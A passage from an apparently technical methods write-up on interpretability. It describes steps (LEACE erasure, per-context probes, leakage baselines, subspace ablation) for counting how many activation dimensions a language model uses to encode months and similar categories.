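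4. **Look for extra dimensions.** Erase all the differences between class means with LEACE, then train a separate probe in each context. If it can still identify the month, category information extends beyond the class means. Count the additional dimensions by estimating the interaction components in two halves, as in step 2.

5. **Measure the leakage that errors would cause.** LEACE leaves some information behind on new data even when there is no interaction. Generate artificial activations with the same month effects, context effects and covariance but no interaction, and run them through steps 2 to 4. Only leakage above this level counts as evidence of extra dimensions.

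6. **Test for other content.** Measure purity and collateral damage for the year, the topic and the sentiment of the passage. Compare each result with random subspaces of the same width and with subspaces for arbitrary groups of words.

7. **Remove each subspace from the running model.** Do this for the class means and the interactions separately, at the layer in question and every later one. Compare the damage with random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions and carry the same variance. Measure questions that depend on the month as well as questions that don't.

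Steps 3 and 4 separate the possible answers:

| Result | Class means | Months readable within a context after erasing the means? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer directions than categories | Fewer than 11 dimensions, no leakage | No |
| One per category, apart from the shared part | 11 dimensions | No |
| More directions than categories | Any number | Yes, in enough dimensions to bring the total above 12 |
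| Redundant copies only | Any number | No, although a new probe succeeds after one removes only the old probe's direction |

Adding passages without any month would raise the limit for the class means to 12.

The total number of dimensions matters because a family's class means can take up few dimensions while its interactions take up many. The class means of the twelve months might lie on a circle in two dimensions while interactions fill another twenty, for a total of 22, more than the number of months. If interactions filled only five, the total would be seven, fewer than the number of months, but an analysis of the class means alone would still miss five of the seven.

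Extra features may not add dimensions, so they need a separate test. For parts of speech, one would compare nouns that take a plural with nouns that don't, and check whether the same difference appears among words of other classes. If it does, and changing it alters the relevant predictions but not the part of speech, the model has a feature missing from the list of categories.

The result of step 7 determines how much weight to give the count. If removing the interaction subspace makes the model worse at questions about months in particular contexts, and removing random subspaces doesn't, the model relies on those dimensions. If removing the interaction subspace makes no difference, the information may be a by-product of earlier processing, or later layers may recover it from other tokens or through a nonlinear readout that the removal didn't block.
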